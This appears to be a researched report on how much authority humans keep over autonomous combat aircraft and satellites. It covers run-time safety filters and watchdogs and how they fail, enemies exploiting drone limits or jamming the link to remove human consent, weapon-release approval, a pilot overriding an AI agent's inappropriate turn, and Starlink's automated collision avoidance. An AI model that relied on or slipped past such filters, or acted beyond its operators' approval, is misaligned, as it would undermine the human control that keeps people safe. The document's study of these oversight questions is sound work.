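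The researchers also applied a "watchdog" to the flight data, a statistical model that uses the network's internal activity to predict how well it will perform. Predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite lost its target. That could be long enough for a person to step in, whereas a filter may act only in the last seconds. But a watchdog only warns. The researchers left a full account of their safety filter's performance to later work, so the flight shows that the network stayed within the Sun limit, but not that a filter would have enforced it.

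### Does choosing the limits amount to deciding?

The Air Force Research Laboratory has built a prototype around the idea that software limits can stand in for a human decision. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe an operator on the loop who selects a trained network for a satellite's mission, sets its safety limits and can override it with scripted commands. They define an autonomous system as one that pursues goals within "delegated and bounded authority". On this view, the filter that enforces the limits carries out the operator's decision, whatever commands the network outputs.

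Software limits can largely stand in for a human decision about the outcomes they exclude. By setting a floor of 18,700 feet, a commander decides that the aircraft won't fly lower, and that decision holds even if the commander is busy or unconscious.

But a limit only excludes some actions and leaves the choice among the rest to the AI. In the separation example, the AI may pass the other aircraft on either side, follow it or turn away. If the other aircraft is a foreign patrol near a border, following it could provoke a confrontation even while satisfying the separation rule. The commander chose only the 150-metre separation, so the decision to follow would be the AI's.

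The commander may not know what the limit permits, either. Engineers choose α, the model and the backup manoeuvre, and in the example changing α changed the permitted speed tenfold. An operator who sees only a box marked "minimum distance" decides much less than it appears. A better display would show the speeds permitted at several distances and what the aircraft would do at the limit. Hobbs and colleagues designed their prototype interface with future operators but left studies of its effectiveness for later, so their work doesn't yet show that operators can set limits well.

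A network can also come to rely on its limits. Hobbs and colleagues found that networks trained with a filter may enter risky states and depend on the filter to correct them, unless the training penalises each intervention. The filter then acts during normal flight rather than only as a last resort, so a badly chosen limit does more harm.

### Wrong data

A filter can enforce a limit only as accurately as its sensors report the situation. If a fault makes an aircraft 600 metres away appear to be 900 metres away, the separation rule permits a closing speed of 75 metres per second instead of 45. False data can also make a filter intervene when nothing is wrong, as the stall protection did on Qantas flight 72.

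Defenders of run-time assurance reply that the monitor can check its own inputs, for example by rejecting readings that are out of date or physically implausible. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. This prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the aircraft without Auto GCAS's protection. Defenders can also point out that a pilot in cloud would rely on the same instruments. That is fair, but in clear weather the pilot can look out of the window.

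### When no command satisfies every limit

The diving fighter in the earlier example needed about 290 metres for a 5 g pull-up. With a limit of 4 g, like the one in the X-62A tests, it would need about 380 metres. If the system waits until the jet is 330 metres above the ground, no command satisfies both the ground limit and the g limit.

Calculating the limits together and starting the recovery at 380 metres works if the designer knows both limits beforehand, but not if battle damage suddenly lowers the safe g or another aircraft appears in the recovery path.

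The simulated surveillance aircraft in Agbeyibor and colleagues' study flew into enemy weapons range for the same reason. It used software limits called barrier functions to avoid the ships' weapons zones, but these guaranteed a permitted command only if the zones were far enough apart that one limit applied at a time.

Even compatible limits can be difficult to enforce when there are more of them than controls. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) describes a simulated aircraft with limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways acceleration, but only two control inputs. A filter that enforced the limits on roll rate and sideslip let sideways acceleration exceed its limit. A filter designed for all three kept the aircraft within them, so defenders of software limits can reasonably say that better mathematics solves some of these problems.

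Combining systems adds more limits, and these can conflict. During a missile attack, a jet's jammer may need it to hold a heading, while terrain limits its descent and a wingman blocks the turn. Each limit may be sensible, but together they may leave the jet no safe manoeuvre. Different companies may also have built the layers of the control system, and a filter that can change only waypoints has little direct control over speed or acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues' satellite programme enforced 14 limits at once, covering motion, power, temperature and nearby objects. Some, such as fuel use, could not be written as barrier functions and needed a separate switching monitor.

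The 2021 tutorial compares two ways to handle several limits. A modular system deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it might avoid the ground but then cross a forbidden boundary. An integrated system searches for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but costs far more to develop. If no such manoeuvre exists, either system needs a ranking of the limits, and designers usually specify which ones the aircraft may break.

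That ranking can be a command decision. Whether an aircraft should cross a border to avoid a 10% chance of being shot down depends on the political situation, which an engineer cannot know when writing the software. The commander should therefore set the ranking for each mission.

### What a formula leaves out

A software filter can keep an aircraft within its limits and still stop it from completing its mission. For example, a drone heading for a point directly behind a round no-fly zone may hover at the edge indefinitely, because stopping is the permitted command closest to "fly forward". *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows that a filter can create such unwanted resting points even when the original controller would always have reached its goal. Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026), in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions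 for Linear Systems (Extended)*, warn that switching between filtered and unfiltered control can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone. They give a design that avoids this for one class of simple systems.

Weapons raise a more basic difficulty because a barrier function needs a quantity the system can measure, such as a distance, a load or a temperature, and no sensor measures whether a shot is justified. A designer could define the margin as the amount by which the estimated probability that the target is hostile exceeds 99%, but that estimate would probably come from another learned system, so the filter would depend on the kind of component it was supposed to check.

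Defenders of software limits can reply that nobody has to turn the whole judgement into a formula. A designer can write a simple rule that blocks every weapon release until the system receives a person's consent, and engineers can verify that rule thoroughly. This is probably the best use of software limits on weapons, but a person still has to make the decision that the rule enforces.

### A backup that an enemy can exploit

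Most backup manoeuvres are designed as if the only dangers were a collision or a loss of control. The level turn in the X-62A tests is a good way to avoid a boundary, but at 200 metres per second, a 180-degree turn takes about 37 seconds with 60 degrees of bank and 17 seconds with 75. A missile may arrive before the turn is finished, and a steady turn at constant height makes the jet's path easy to predict. The turn could also leave an opponent behind the jet, in a good position to fire.

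An opponent who knows the limits could exploit them. If the AI must keep 150 metres from every aircraft, an enemy pilot can force it to give way by flying straight at it.

Defenders of software limits have good answers to part of this objection. A filter that gradually corrects commands disturbs the AI's tactics less than a full switch to the backup does. Designers can also provide several backups, and the tutorial mentions an air-collision avoidance system that considers nine manoeuvres. Auto GCAS already has a setting with smaller buffers for low flying.

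Limits for combat could differ in the same way. The ground limit should nearly always stay on, because flying into a hill is as fatal as being hit by a missile. The separation limit might apply only to friendly aircraft, although the jet would then have to identify them correctly. A person should decide when the combat settings apply, because limits that the AI could relax for itself would no longer restrain it.

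## What do pilots still decide when AI flies combat aircraft?

An AI had already flown the X-62A before Singletary and colleagues tested their software limits on it with a human at the controls. During the AI flights, a pilot sat in the cockpit and could take over at any moment. The US Air Force's new uncrewed jets have no cockpit, so whoever directs them depends on a radio link. In both cases software does most of the flying, but how much else it may decide is still an open question.

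### From the simulator to a dogfight

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the X-62A tests under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The programme's developers built AI agents, programs that observe a situation and choose their own actions, and first had them fight in simulated F-16s. Less than three years later, in early December 2022, they loaded the agents into the X-62A at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

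In September 2023, the AI-flown X-62A flew a series of dogfights against a crewed F-16 over about two weeks. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then let the AI attack nose to nose, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in the programme and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Engineers sometimes revised the flight software within a day.

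Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently, but they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that an agent can fly hard, close to another aircraft, without alarming an experienced test pilot, but weak evidence about how often an agent goes wrong. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, having no disengagements would still be compatible with a true disengagement rate of up to about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The lack of disengagements also doesn't show how well the agent fought, because a safety pilot would have had no reason to disengage an agent that flew safely but lost every fight.

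How well the agents fought is still secret. In Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, officials decline to give the win–loss ratio for national security reasons. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said only that the agents "performed well in general". Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, thought asking who won missed much of what the team had tested, and the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called dogfighting a problem to solve so that testing of such AI in the air could begin. This is a fair defence of ACE as a safety experiment, but the published results don't show whether the AI chooses manoeuvres better than a pilot would, which a commander needs to know before deciding whether to let it choose them. Valpiani also said there was no route to certifying an aircraft flown by machine learning.

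### Real sensors and longer range

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A work still lacked real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and any mission other than air-to-air combat.

The first gap has since narrowed. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights. According to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), the target was a T-38 training jet, and an infrared sensor pod tracked it and sent the data to the agent. Infrared sensors measure a target's direction well but its distance poorly, so this is harder than flying against an opponent whose position the agent already has. An intercept only brings the jet into position, though,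 and someone then has to decide whether to shoot.

Another project, Have Remy, taught AI agents to dodge missiles. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin through 2025 to train the agents in simplified, randomised simulations and see whether the skill would carry over to the X-62A. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes a flight late in 2025 in which the crew received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and the AI evaded it. One of those who flew told Aerospace America that the experience was "extremely nauseating". Pilots may be unable to judge a manoeuvre while it is throwing them about, which is one more reason to decide before the flight who has authority over such manoeuvres. Because the missile was simulated, the trial provides little evidence of how the AI would handle a false alarm from a real sensor.

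DARPA's current programme, AI Reinforcements (AIR), focuses on combat beyond visual range, where crews rely on sensors and shared data to find and identify an opponent they can't see. Aerospace America reports that in July 2026 a test pilot took off from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in a modified F-16, handed control to the AI, and took control back to land. *DARPA and USAF Fly AI-controlled VENOM F-16*, an announcement reproduced by Joint Forces News, accurately calls this arrangement "human-on-the-loop experimentation".

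That flight tested the handover but did not test combat. In August, Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* quoted the AIR manager, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, on plans to move from single aircraft to several. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general at DARPA, said in DARPA's July announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of modern war. Longer range gives the human more seconds than a dogfight does, but the human uses them to identify the other aircraft, and an agent's flying skill doesn't help much with that.

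### Wingmen without a cockpit

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is much closer to service. In June, the US Air Force ordered two designs, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril (the prototypes are called YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A), according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The Air Force hopes to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, 500 by 2032 and eventually 1,000.

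The Air Force is buying the mission autonomy software separately from the airframes. Six companies are eligible to supply it, three of them are competing first, and the Air Force plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027. A government-owned software architecture lets the Air Force move the software from one aircraft to another. So a pilot who knows how an FQ-44A behaved last year may find that it behaves differently with new software.

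Operators have directed the prototypes from the ground and, more recently, from a fighter. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a flight of more than four hours in which a person at a ground console switched on the YFQ-42A's autonomy and sent it mission-level commands. F-22 pilots practised with a stand-in, General Atomics' MQ-20 drone. In the first of those flights, in October 2025, the pilot used a tablet in the cockpit, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*.

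A year later, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A for the first time. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, writes that the pilot gave "high-level directives", which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot was on the loop for the flying. The Vanguard USA's *F-22 pilot directs Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA in flight test* notes that there was only one drone, so the flight did not answer the earlier question of how many a pilot can supervise.

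A YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert during testing in 2026, and the type was grounded for a month before flights resumed in May.

### Who authorised the first shot?

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target" that existed only as data. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) calls the missile live, while an Air Force spokesperson quoted in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) calls it inert. Both descriptions would fit a missile with a working motor and no warhead.

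Anduril's Mark Shushnar said that in the live-fire test, the company's software received a target track, "an operator tasked the aircraft to engage the target", and the aircraft fired as instructed. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that the operator was on the ground, but the Air Force's and Anduril's statements don't include that detail. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states the general principle that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator".

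That account puts the operator in the loop for the attack. But in the same release, General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes, says a CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if the human approves the engagement and the software then works through the steps and picks the moment to fire, which would put the human's approval some time before the launch.

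Conditions can change between the operator's approval of an attack and the drone's shot. If the drone needs 60 seconds to reach a firing position, a jet flying at 300 metres per second covers 18 kilometres in that time, and a friendly aircraft could easily enter the area. The operator's control therefore depends on being able to withdraw approval until the missile leaves the aircraft. The Air Force's statements about human control would be more informative if they specified how long an approval lasts and what cancels it.

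A digital target also can't test identification. The July shot showed that the aircraft fires on command, but there was no risk of the operator approving an attack on the wrong aircraft. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that General Atomics' drone followed in November with an AIM-120 shot from its internal weapons bay.

The Royal Australian Air Force had used a real target seven months before the American shot. On 8 December 2025, a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. Boeing (2025) describes the human roles unusually clearly:

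1. The MQ-28, a crewed F/A-18F Super Hornet and an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar surveillance aircraft, took off from separate places.
2. An operator aboard the E-7A took custody of the MQ-28 and oversaw its safety and the engagement.
3. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28, then identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data.
4. The MQ-28 adjusted its position.
5. The E-7A authorised the engagement, and the MQ-28 fired.

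In the Australian trial, an operator in a surveillance aircraft had authority over the shot, rather than the fighter pilot flying beside the drone. Such an operator has a wider view and isn't busy flying a fighter, but depends on other people's sensors and on the links that carry their data. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* discusses a similar choice, between control by a pilot in a cockpit and control from a command centre, and predicts that command arrangements will matter as much for the future of air power as the drones themselves. The trial suggests dividing the work, so that the nearby pilot supplies knowledge and someone less busy gives consent. But this division also makes it easier for each to assume that the other has checked the target.

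### One mission, step by step

A US Navy demonstration in California shows what a commander's order to such aircraft can look like. Two jet-powered target drones flew with autonomy software while a simulated F/A-18 acted as mission lead, according to Southern Maryland News Net. The lead ordered the drones to defend set patrol positions, and they responded as ordered when two simulated enemy aircraft approached.

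In the example mission below, which is based on these trials, an F-22 pilot directs one CCA. The last column shows a cautious design, not the Air Force's procedure, which the service has said little about in public.

| Stage | What the human commands | What the software chooses | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | The patrol area, height limits and forbidden zones | Speed and path | The drone flies to an agreed holding point |
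| Patrol | Which part of the area matters most | Where to fly and where to point the sensors | It patrols for an agreed time, then goes home |
| Intruder | Whether to intercept | The turn and the approach | It breaks off and keeps clear of crewed aircraft |
| Attack | Whether the target is hostile and whether to fire | Firing position, and the moment within approved limits | It does not fire, and any earlier approval lapses |
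| Missile fired at the drone | Rules set before take-off | Evasive turn and decoys | It defends itself as before |
| Return | When to leave | Path and landing | It follows a fixed route home |

If a drone fires unless someone vetoes the shot, it will also fire when the link fails or the pilot doesn't respond. An enemy could then remove the human from the decision by jamming the link. For any weapon on an uncrewed jet, this is a stronger reason to require human consent before firing than the risk of a distracted pilot.

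It is harder to decide whether consent the operator gave before the link failed should still count. If it lapses at once, an opponent can save the target by jamming the link at the right moment. If it stays valid, the drone may act on information that is minutes old. A reasonable compromise seems to be to keep the consent valid for a short time, provided the drone tracks the same target continuously. The operator could choose the time limit for each mission.

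Rules for how a drone moves after losing contact with its pilot have to balance predictability against usefulness. Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, points out that traditional aircraft follow a fixed set of pre-approved actions when they lose contact, so everyone knows what they will do. That prevents collisions, but if every drone goes home when its link fails, an enemy with a strong jammer can send them all home without firing a shot. A drone that continues its task is more useful but harder for nearby pilots to predict. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* notes that the Air Force still has to see how the drones perform in conditions that include jamming and interrupted communications.

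### An inappropriate turn

Major Greg Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the YFQ-42A. In a personal account for the website War on the Rocks in September 2026, he says his greatest challenge came when a single keystroke changed his job from pilot to "something like a dog handler".

Search describes the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside an area on the map, and work out which way to turn to stay inside it. This would have been easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot. An expert was on call, and Search was there to override the agent if necessary. When the aircraft made what he calls an inappropriate turn, he commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand. This reduced the risk of another unexpected turn and a possible mid-air collision.

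Search argues that operators should expect surprises from AI agents and judge each one on its merits, rather than stop everything unexpected. Aircrews have learned to treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction, which makes sense for software that follows coded rules, because it shouldn't do anything it wasn't programmed to do. But the Air Force buys agents to find solutions a person may not anticipate. If operators cancel everything unfamiliar, the Air Force pays for autonomous aircraft and uses them as remotely controlled drones.

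His example is a routine patrol in which one corner of the area becomes unavailable. A human pilot adjusts the route a little, while an agent may cut across the corner to cover more ground. Under current guidance, somebody would then have to amend an aircraft manual, take the matter to Air Force headquarters or leave it alone. He proposes one manual for everyone who supervises agents, whatever the aircraft. He rejects having senior leaders dictate how units use the drones, because he thinks the people who fight with them should decide what is valuable. He also thinks "expect the unexpected" is too vague to help anyone and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is the wrong place for such detail.

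The manual would grade tasks by how hard they are for the agent. An agent trained to support ground troops in a rectangular area might handle a different mission in another rectangle better than the same mission in an area of a different shape. The manual would state risks as probabilities, drawn from simulators that map where the agent is reliable and corrected for sensors that work less well in combat. It would also rate tasks that need frequent commands as harder for the agent, because the operator's attention is limited. Search thinks one person might manage hundreds of drones on fixed patrols, but a pilot racing to intercept an enemy may manage only one command every five minutes.

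Even in the future he imagines, he would not let the agent select targets or use weapons. So his argument for tolerating surprises applies mostly to how the aircraft moves.

### When to stop a surprising move

Search's intervention and his advice are easier to reconcile if one compares the harm of the two possible mistakes. A supervisor who sees a strange turn can stop a good move or let a bad one continue. If *p* is the probability that the turn is a fault, stopping it is the better choice when:

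*p × harm of letting a fault continue > (1 − p) × harm of stopping a good move*

In a flight test, stopping a good turn wastes a test point, while letting a faulty one continue could cause a collision. If the collision is a thousand times worse than the wasted test point, the pilot should stop the turn whenever the chance of a fault exceeds about 0.1%. This is nearly the same as the traditional rule, which Search was right to follow. In combat, the drone may be turning to draw a missile away from the pilot, and stopping it could get the pilot killed. If stopping a good turn is as bad as allowing a faulty one, the threshold rises to 50%.

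Suppose that an agent made 40 surprising turns in 1,000 simulator runs, and engineers found that ten of them were faults. Without other evidence, a surprising turn has a 25% chance of being a fault. A test pilot should stop the turn, but a combat pilot should let it continue or send a mild correction, such as a safer heading, which is less disruptive than cancelling the whole task. Figures like these would help more than an instruction to be open-minded, though their accuracy depends on how closely the simulator matches real combat. Supervisors can't do this calculation in flight, so instructors would have to turn it into simple habits for each kind of task.

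There are good reasons to keep the traditional practice as the default. It is quick, easy to teach and hard for operators to talk themselves out of. The students in Skitka's experiments followed most of an aid's wrong instructions even with accurate gauges in front of them. A manual that tells operators to expect clever surprises could make this worse, because any fault can look clever for a few seconds. Search wants a stronger norm of judgement, but he gives no example from live flight of a surprise that turned out to be correct, and the one surprise he reports was a mistake.

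### What the supervisor has to see

A supervisor can't tell from an unexpected turn alone whether it is a good maneuver or a fault. It would be most useful to show the agent's intended path for the next half-minute or so on the same map as the boundary and the other aircraft. A supervisor could then have seen, before deciding, whether the YFQ-42A's planned turn led back into the area by a longer route. If the path led outside, the supervisor would have needed no further explanation.

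The supervisor also needs to know which inputs the agent is acting on. A hard turn away from empty sky looks like a fault until the display shows a missile warning that the pilot hasn't received. If the agent and the pilot have the same data and the turn still makes no sense, a fault is much more likely. Search adds that, before take-off, operators can compare the inputs the agent should receive that day with those it was trained on. The pilot would have reason to be less tolerant of unexplained manoeuvres after a warning that live conditions had moved outside the range of the training inputs. The same applies after a recent software update, since Search notes that even an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data can fail because of a new bug.

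A written reason from the agent would be less valuable than a path or a sensor reading, which the pilot can compare with other evidence. A written reason also takes time to read, and a program can generate a plausible one for a bad turn.

All of this takes attention, which may be scarce. Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* suggests that a drone wingman could help by flying ahead and drawing fire. The pilot would then be free from evasive manoeuvres and have more time to compare sensors and check for civilians before a strike. This is plausible as long as the drone needs little supervision. If its behaviour keeps puzzling the pilot, the pilot will spend the saved time working out what it is doing.

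A pilot can let a drone continue an unexplained turn for a few seconds if the sky around it is clear. But a pilot who doesn't understand why the drone has chosen a particular aircraft as a target should refuse to let it fire, even if that means missing an opportunity. In most fights the drone can come round again after an unnecessary refusal, but a missile hit can't be undone.

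## How much do controllers and crews leave to a spacecraft?

A pilot directing a combat drone may have seconds to judge an unexpected turn, while satellite controllers usually have days before a close approach. SpaceX nevertheless lets software aboard its Starlink internet satellites plan avoidance manoeuvres, largely because there are so many warnings to handle. A probe at Mars or Pluto needs autonomy because of the signal delay. Neither reason applies strongly to a crewed spacecraft near Earth, but software still does most of the docking.

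### How likely is a collision?

NASA's handbook (2026) divides collision avoidance into three steps. Screening compares a satellite's expected path with those of other known objects and lists every conjunction, or predicted close approach. Risk assessment estimates how likely a collision is and how much debris it would create. Mitigation is usually a short thruster burn that changes the satellite's path.

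Nobody knows exactly where either object will be, so the second step deals in probabilities. The analyst takes the moment of closest approach and looks at the plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion. Adding the two objects' radii gives a single radius, *R*, and the objects collide if their centres pass within that distance of each other. *CAMmary* (2025), a review of methods for designing avoidance manoeuvres, notes that the calculation becomes much simpler if the probability density is treated as constant across the combined object. This works when the objects are small compared with the uncertainty about their positions. Multiplying the density at the expected miss by the area πR² gives:

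*probability ≈ R²/(2σxσy) × exp[−½(x²/σx² + y²/σy²)]*

*x* and *y* are the expected miss distances along two axes, and σx and σy are the uncertainties (standard deviations) on the same axes. Suppose *R* is 10 metres, the uncertainties are 200 and 100 metres, and the expected miss distances are also 200 and 100 metres. The first part is 100 ÷ 40,000 = 0.0025. The exponent is −1, so the exponential factor is about 0.37. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 0.0009, or one in 1,100.

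NASA recommends acting when the probability of a collision exceeds one in 10,000, a threshold that much of the industry shares, so its controllers would plan a manoeuvre in this example. In a July filing to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) gives its threshold as three in 10 million. The probability in the example is about 3,000 times higher.

The two thresholds are closer in distance than they sound. With the same uncertainties and a miss along the first axis only, NASA's threshold requires action inside about 510 metres and SpaceX's inside about 850. But the area inside the wider limit is 2.8 times as large, so an operator using it would manoeuvre nearly three times as often if misses were spread evenly. Someone has to decide once whether the extra safety is worth the fuel and disruption, and the software then applies that decision to every conjunction.

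A low probability can also be misleading. The table keeps the expected miss at 200 and 100 metres and changes only the uncertainty.

| Uncertainties | Probability of collision | Above NASA's threshold? | Above SpaceX's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 25 m | 0.0000000045 | No | No |
| 100 and 50 m | 0.00018 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 and 100 m | 0.00092 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 and 1,000 m | 0.000025 | No | Yes |

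In the first row, good tracking shows that the objects will miss. In the last, the tracking is so poor that the objects could be almost anywhere, which spreads the probability over a wide area and makes the conjunction look safer than the one in the row above. Analysts call this the "dilution region". *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) treats it as a known deficiency of the measure. A stricter threshold catches some of these cases. NASA also tells operators to check whether the tracking data are good enough to act on, because a manoeuvre planned from bad data can make a collision more likely.

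Controllers must then choose when to move the spacecraft. An early manoeuvre can be small but is often unnecessary, because most conjunctions turn out to be harmless once more tracking data arrive. A late one is larger and more disruptive. NASA offers no clear rule, and notes that the choice often depends on practical matters such as whether staff will be available later.

### A manoeuvre every 76 seconds

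This process is manageable for one satellite. GMV (2022), a contractor that develops avoidance software for the European Space Agency (ESA), estimates that a typical satellite in low orbit receives hundreds of alerts a week, about two of which an analyst must review in detail. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 satellites would need 20,000 detailed reviews a week.

SpaceX reports that its first-generation Starlink satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, and its second generation made 142,015. Together that is 207,152, or one every 76 seconds. If a person spent 15 minutes checking each one, SpaceX would need about 36 people working eight-hour shifts every day. That would be expensive, but a company of its size could afford it. The reviews might still achieve little, since Skitka's experiments suggest that people who approve one correct proposal after another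 will miss many of the wrong ones.

Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* reports that Starlink satellites made 148,696 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the previous six months. De Selding gave a lower figure of 144,404 for the six months to May 2025 in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. He cautions that SpaceX had lowered its threshold for manoeuvring, which makes it hard to tell how much more dangerous the orbits have become. The fleet has also grown. Ten satellites belonging to other operators account for about 13,500 of the latest manoeuvres, and the worst of them caused 1,809.

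A 2023 paper by engineers from NASA, SpaceX and other companies, Hejduk, Miller and colleagues' *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, describes how a Starlink satellite in its working orbit plans these manoeuvres:

1. About every ten minutes, the software works out the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours.
2. If the satellite will drift out of the small box assigned to it, the software plans a manoeuvre to keep it inside.
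3. It checks the planned path against a list of nearby objects that SpaceX has uploaded.
4. If a conjunction is too risky, it changes the plan and checks again.
5. It sends the plan to the ground at the next opportunity.

Only the collision-avoidance software can change the plan for the next 12 hours. The list in step 3 comes from the US Space Force, which screens paths every eight hours. SpaceX asks it to screen an unusually large volume around each satellite, so the list also includes objects that the satellite might meet only after moving.

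People at SpaceX therefore keep control of the threshold, the box and the satellite's overall route. NASA also considers it imperative that operators be able to pause or abort any automated manoeuvre from the ground. This veto is useful when controllers already know of a problem, for example because another operator has phoned them. It is much less useful as a check on ordinary manoeuvres, because a new one begins every 76 seconds.

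SpaceX argues that requiring human approval could also be dangerous. *Stargaze*, the company's announcement of its tracking system, describes a close approach in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and one whose operator was not sharing its planned path. The two were due to pass about 9,000 metres apart until, five hours beforehand, the other satellite manoeuvred and cut the distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX's network detected the change, and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour. SpaceX says the outcome might have been different if observations had been less frequent, screening slower or human approval necessary.

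Of those three, the case is much stronger for faster observation and screening. NASA warns that results for a path submitted just after one of the eight-hourly screenings can take up to 16 hours, which would have been far too late. A controller who took half an hour to approve the manoeuvre would still have had time to spare. Human approval would be a more serious obstacle if hundreds of warnings came at once, as could happen when a solar storm disturbs the upper atmosphere and makes satellites' paths harder to predict.

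### When both satellites move

Software can avoid a piece of debris fairly easily because debris doesn't react, but another working satellite might. Suppose satellite A is due to pass 100 metres above satellite B. A's software raises A by 400 metres, which would leave a gap of 500. Meanwhile, B's software raises B by 500 metres, which would put it 400 metres above A's original path. Either manoeuvre would have worked alone, but together they put both satellites at the same height.

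Hejduk and colleagues write that a very similar scenario led to the 2009 collision between an Iridium communications satellite and the Russian Cosmos 2251. The comparison is loose, because Cosmos 2251 had been dead for years and could not have maneuvered. The danger they describe is still real, and it resembles the one at Überlingen, where two crews took instructions from different sources.

The simplest way for two operators to keep their spacecraft from colliding is to agree beforehand that only one side will move. Under an agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites move out of the way, while NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and then keeps to the plan. Hejduk and colleagues find that this works well, though one side has to make all the avoidance manoeuvres and the other gives up the freedom to change its plans.

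For satellites passing through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX divides responsibility by time. The other operator moves its satellite if the conjunction is still a long way off, and SpaceX takes over as it gets closer. If the other operator fails to act, SpaceX still can. SpaceX reports that, outside such agreements, other operators' satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in the six months.

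These arrangements fail when both fleets plan their own manoeuvres at short notice, because neither can send the other its plans in time. Even if the operators have agreed that one fleet will do all the avoiding, the other may start a routine orbit correction at the same moment.

### How Starling claimed a conjunction

NASA had a reason to solve this problem because its four small Starling satellites flew close to one of Starlink's orbits and also planned their own manoeuvres. Newman, who oversees NASA's work on close approaches in orbit, notes that the two fleets would risk colliding unless someone screened each fleet's plans before it manoeuvred.

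The partners first considered a shared list that would accept a new path only if it caused no risky conjunctions. They found that this would put the burden of avoiding conjunctions on whichever operator updated its path next. Operators could exploit the rule by updating less often, but safety requires more frequent updates. The list would also have to accept a dead satellite's path, even if it caused risky conjunctions.

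The partners also considered letting a central authority decide which operator should move. Operators would have had to reveal much about their satellites and accept the authority's rules, and the authority could not have forced an operator to comply. The partners chose a much looser system, in which a ground computer screens each new path in under a minute and posts every risky conjunction on a shared board. Either operator can claim responsibility for the conjunction or refuse it, and if one refuses, the other knows to act. Licensing agencies can later review the record and deal with operators who never take their turn.

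The experiment was planned to run for nine months from January 2024. The partners lowered the risk threshold so that harmless conjunctions would trigger the system. People monitored it, with kill switches available, and planned to handle any serious conjunction manually. NASA reports that Starling took responsibility for a conjunction with a Starlink satellite, then planned and flew the avoidance manoeuvre by itself. This is good evidence that two automated fleets can hand over responsibility, but weaker evidence that the board would work with thousands of satellites or with operators who have less reason to cooperate than NASA and SpaceX did.

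SpaceX now runs a screening service of this kind that other operators can use for free. Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* gives a typical response time of under a minute and lists a 24-hour contact for its collision-avoidance staff.

Right-of-way rules could settle in advance which satellite should move in some cases. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, a NASA simulation based on a recent catalogue of objects, found that the choice of rule affects both how efficiently satellites avoid collisions and who has to manoeuvre. For example, making the lighter satellite move shared the manoeuvres more equitably.

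### Europe's slower handover

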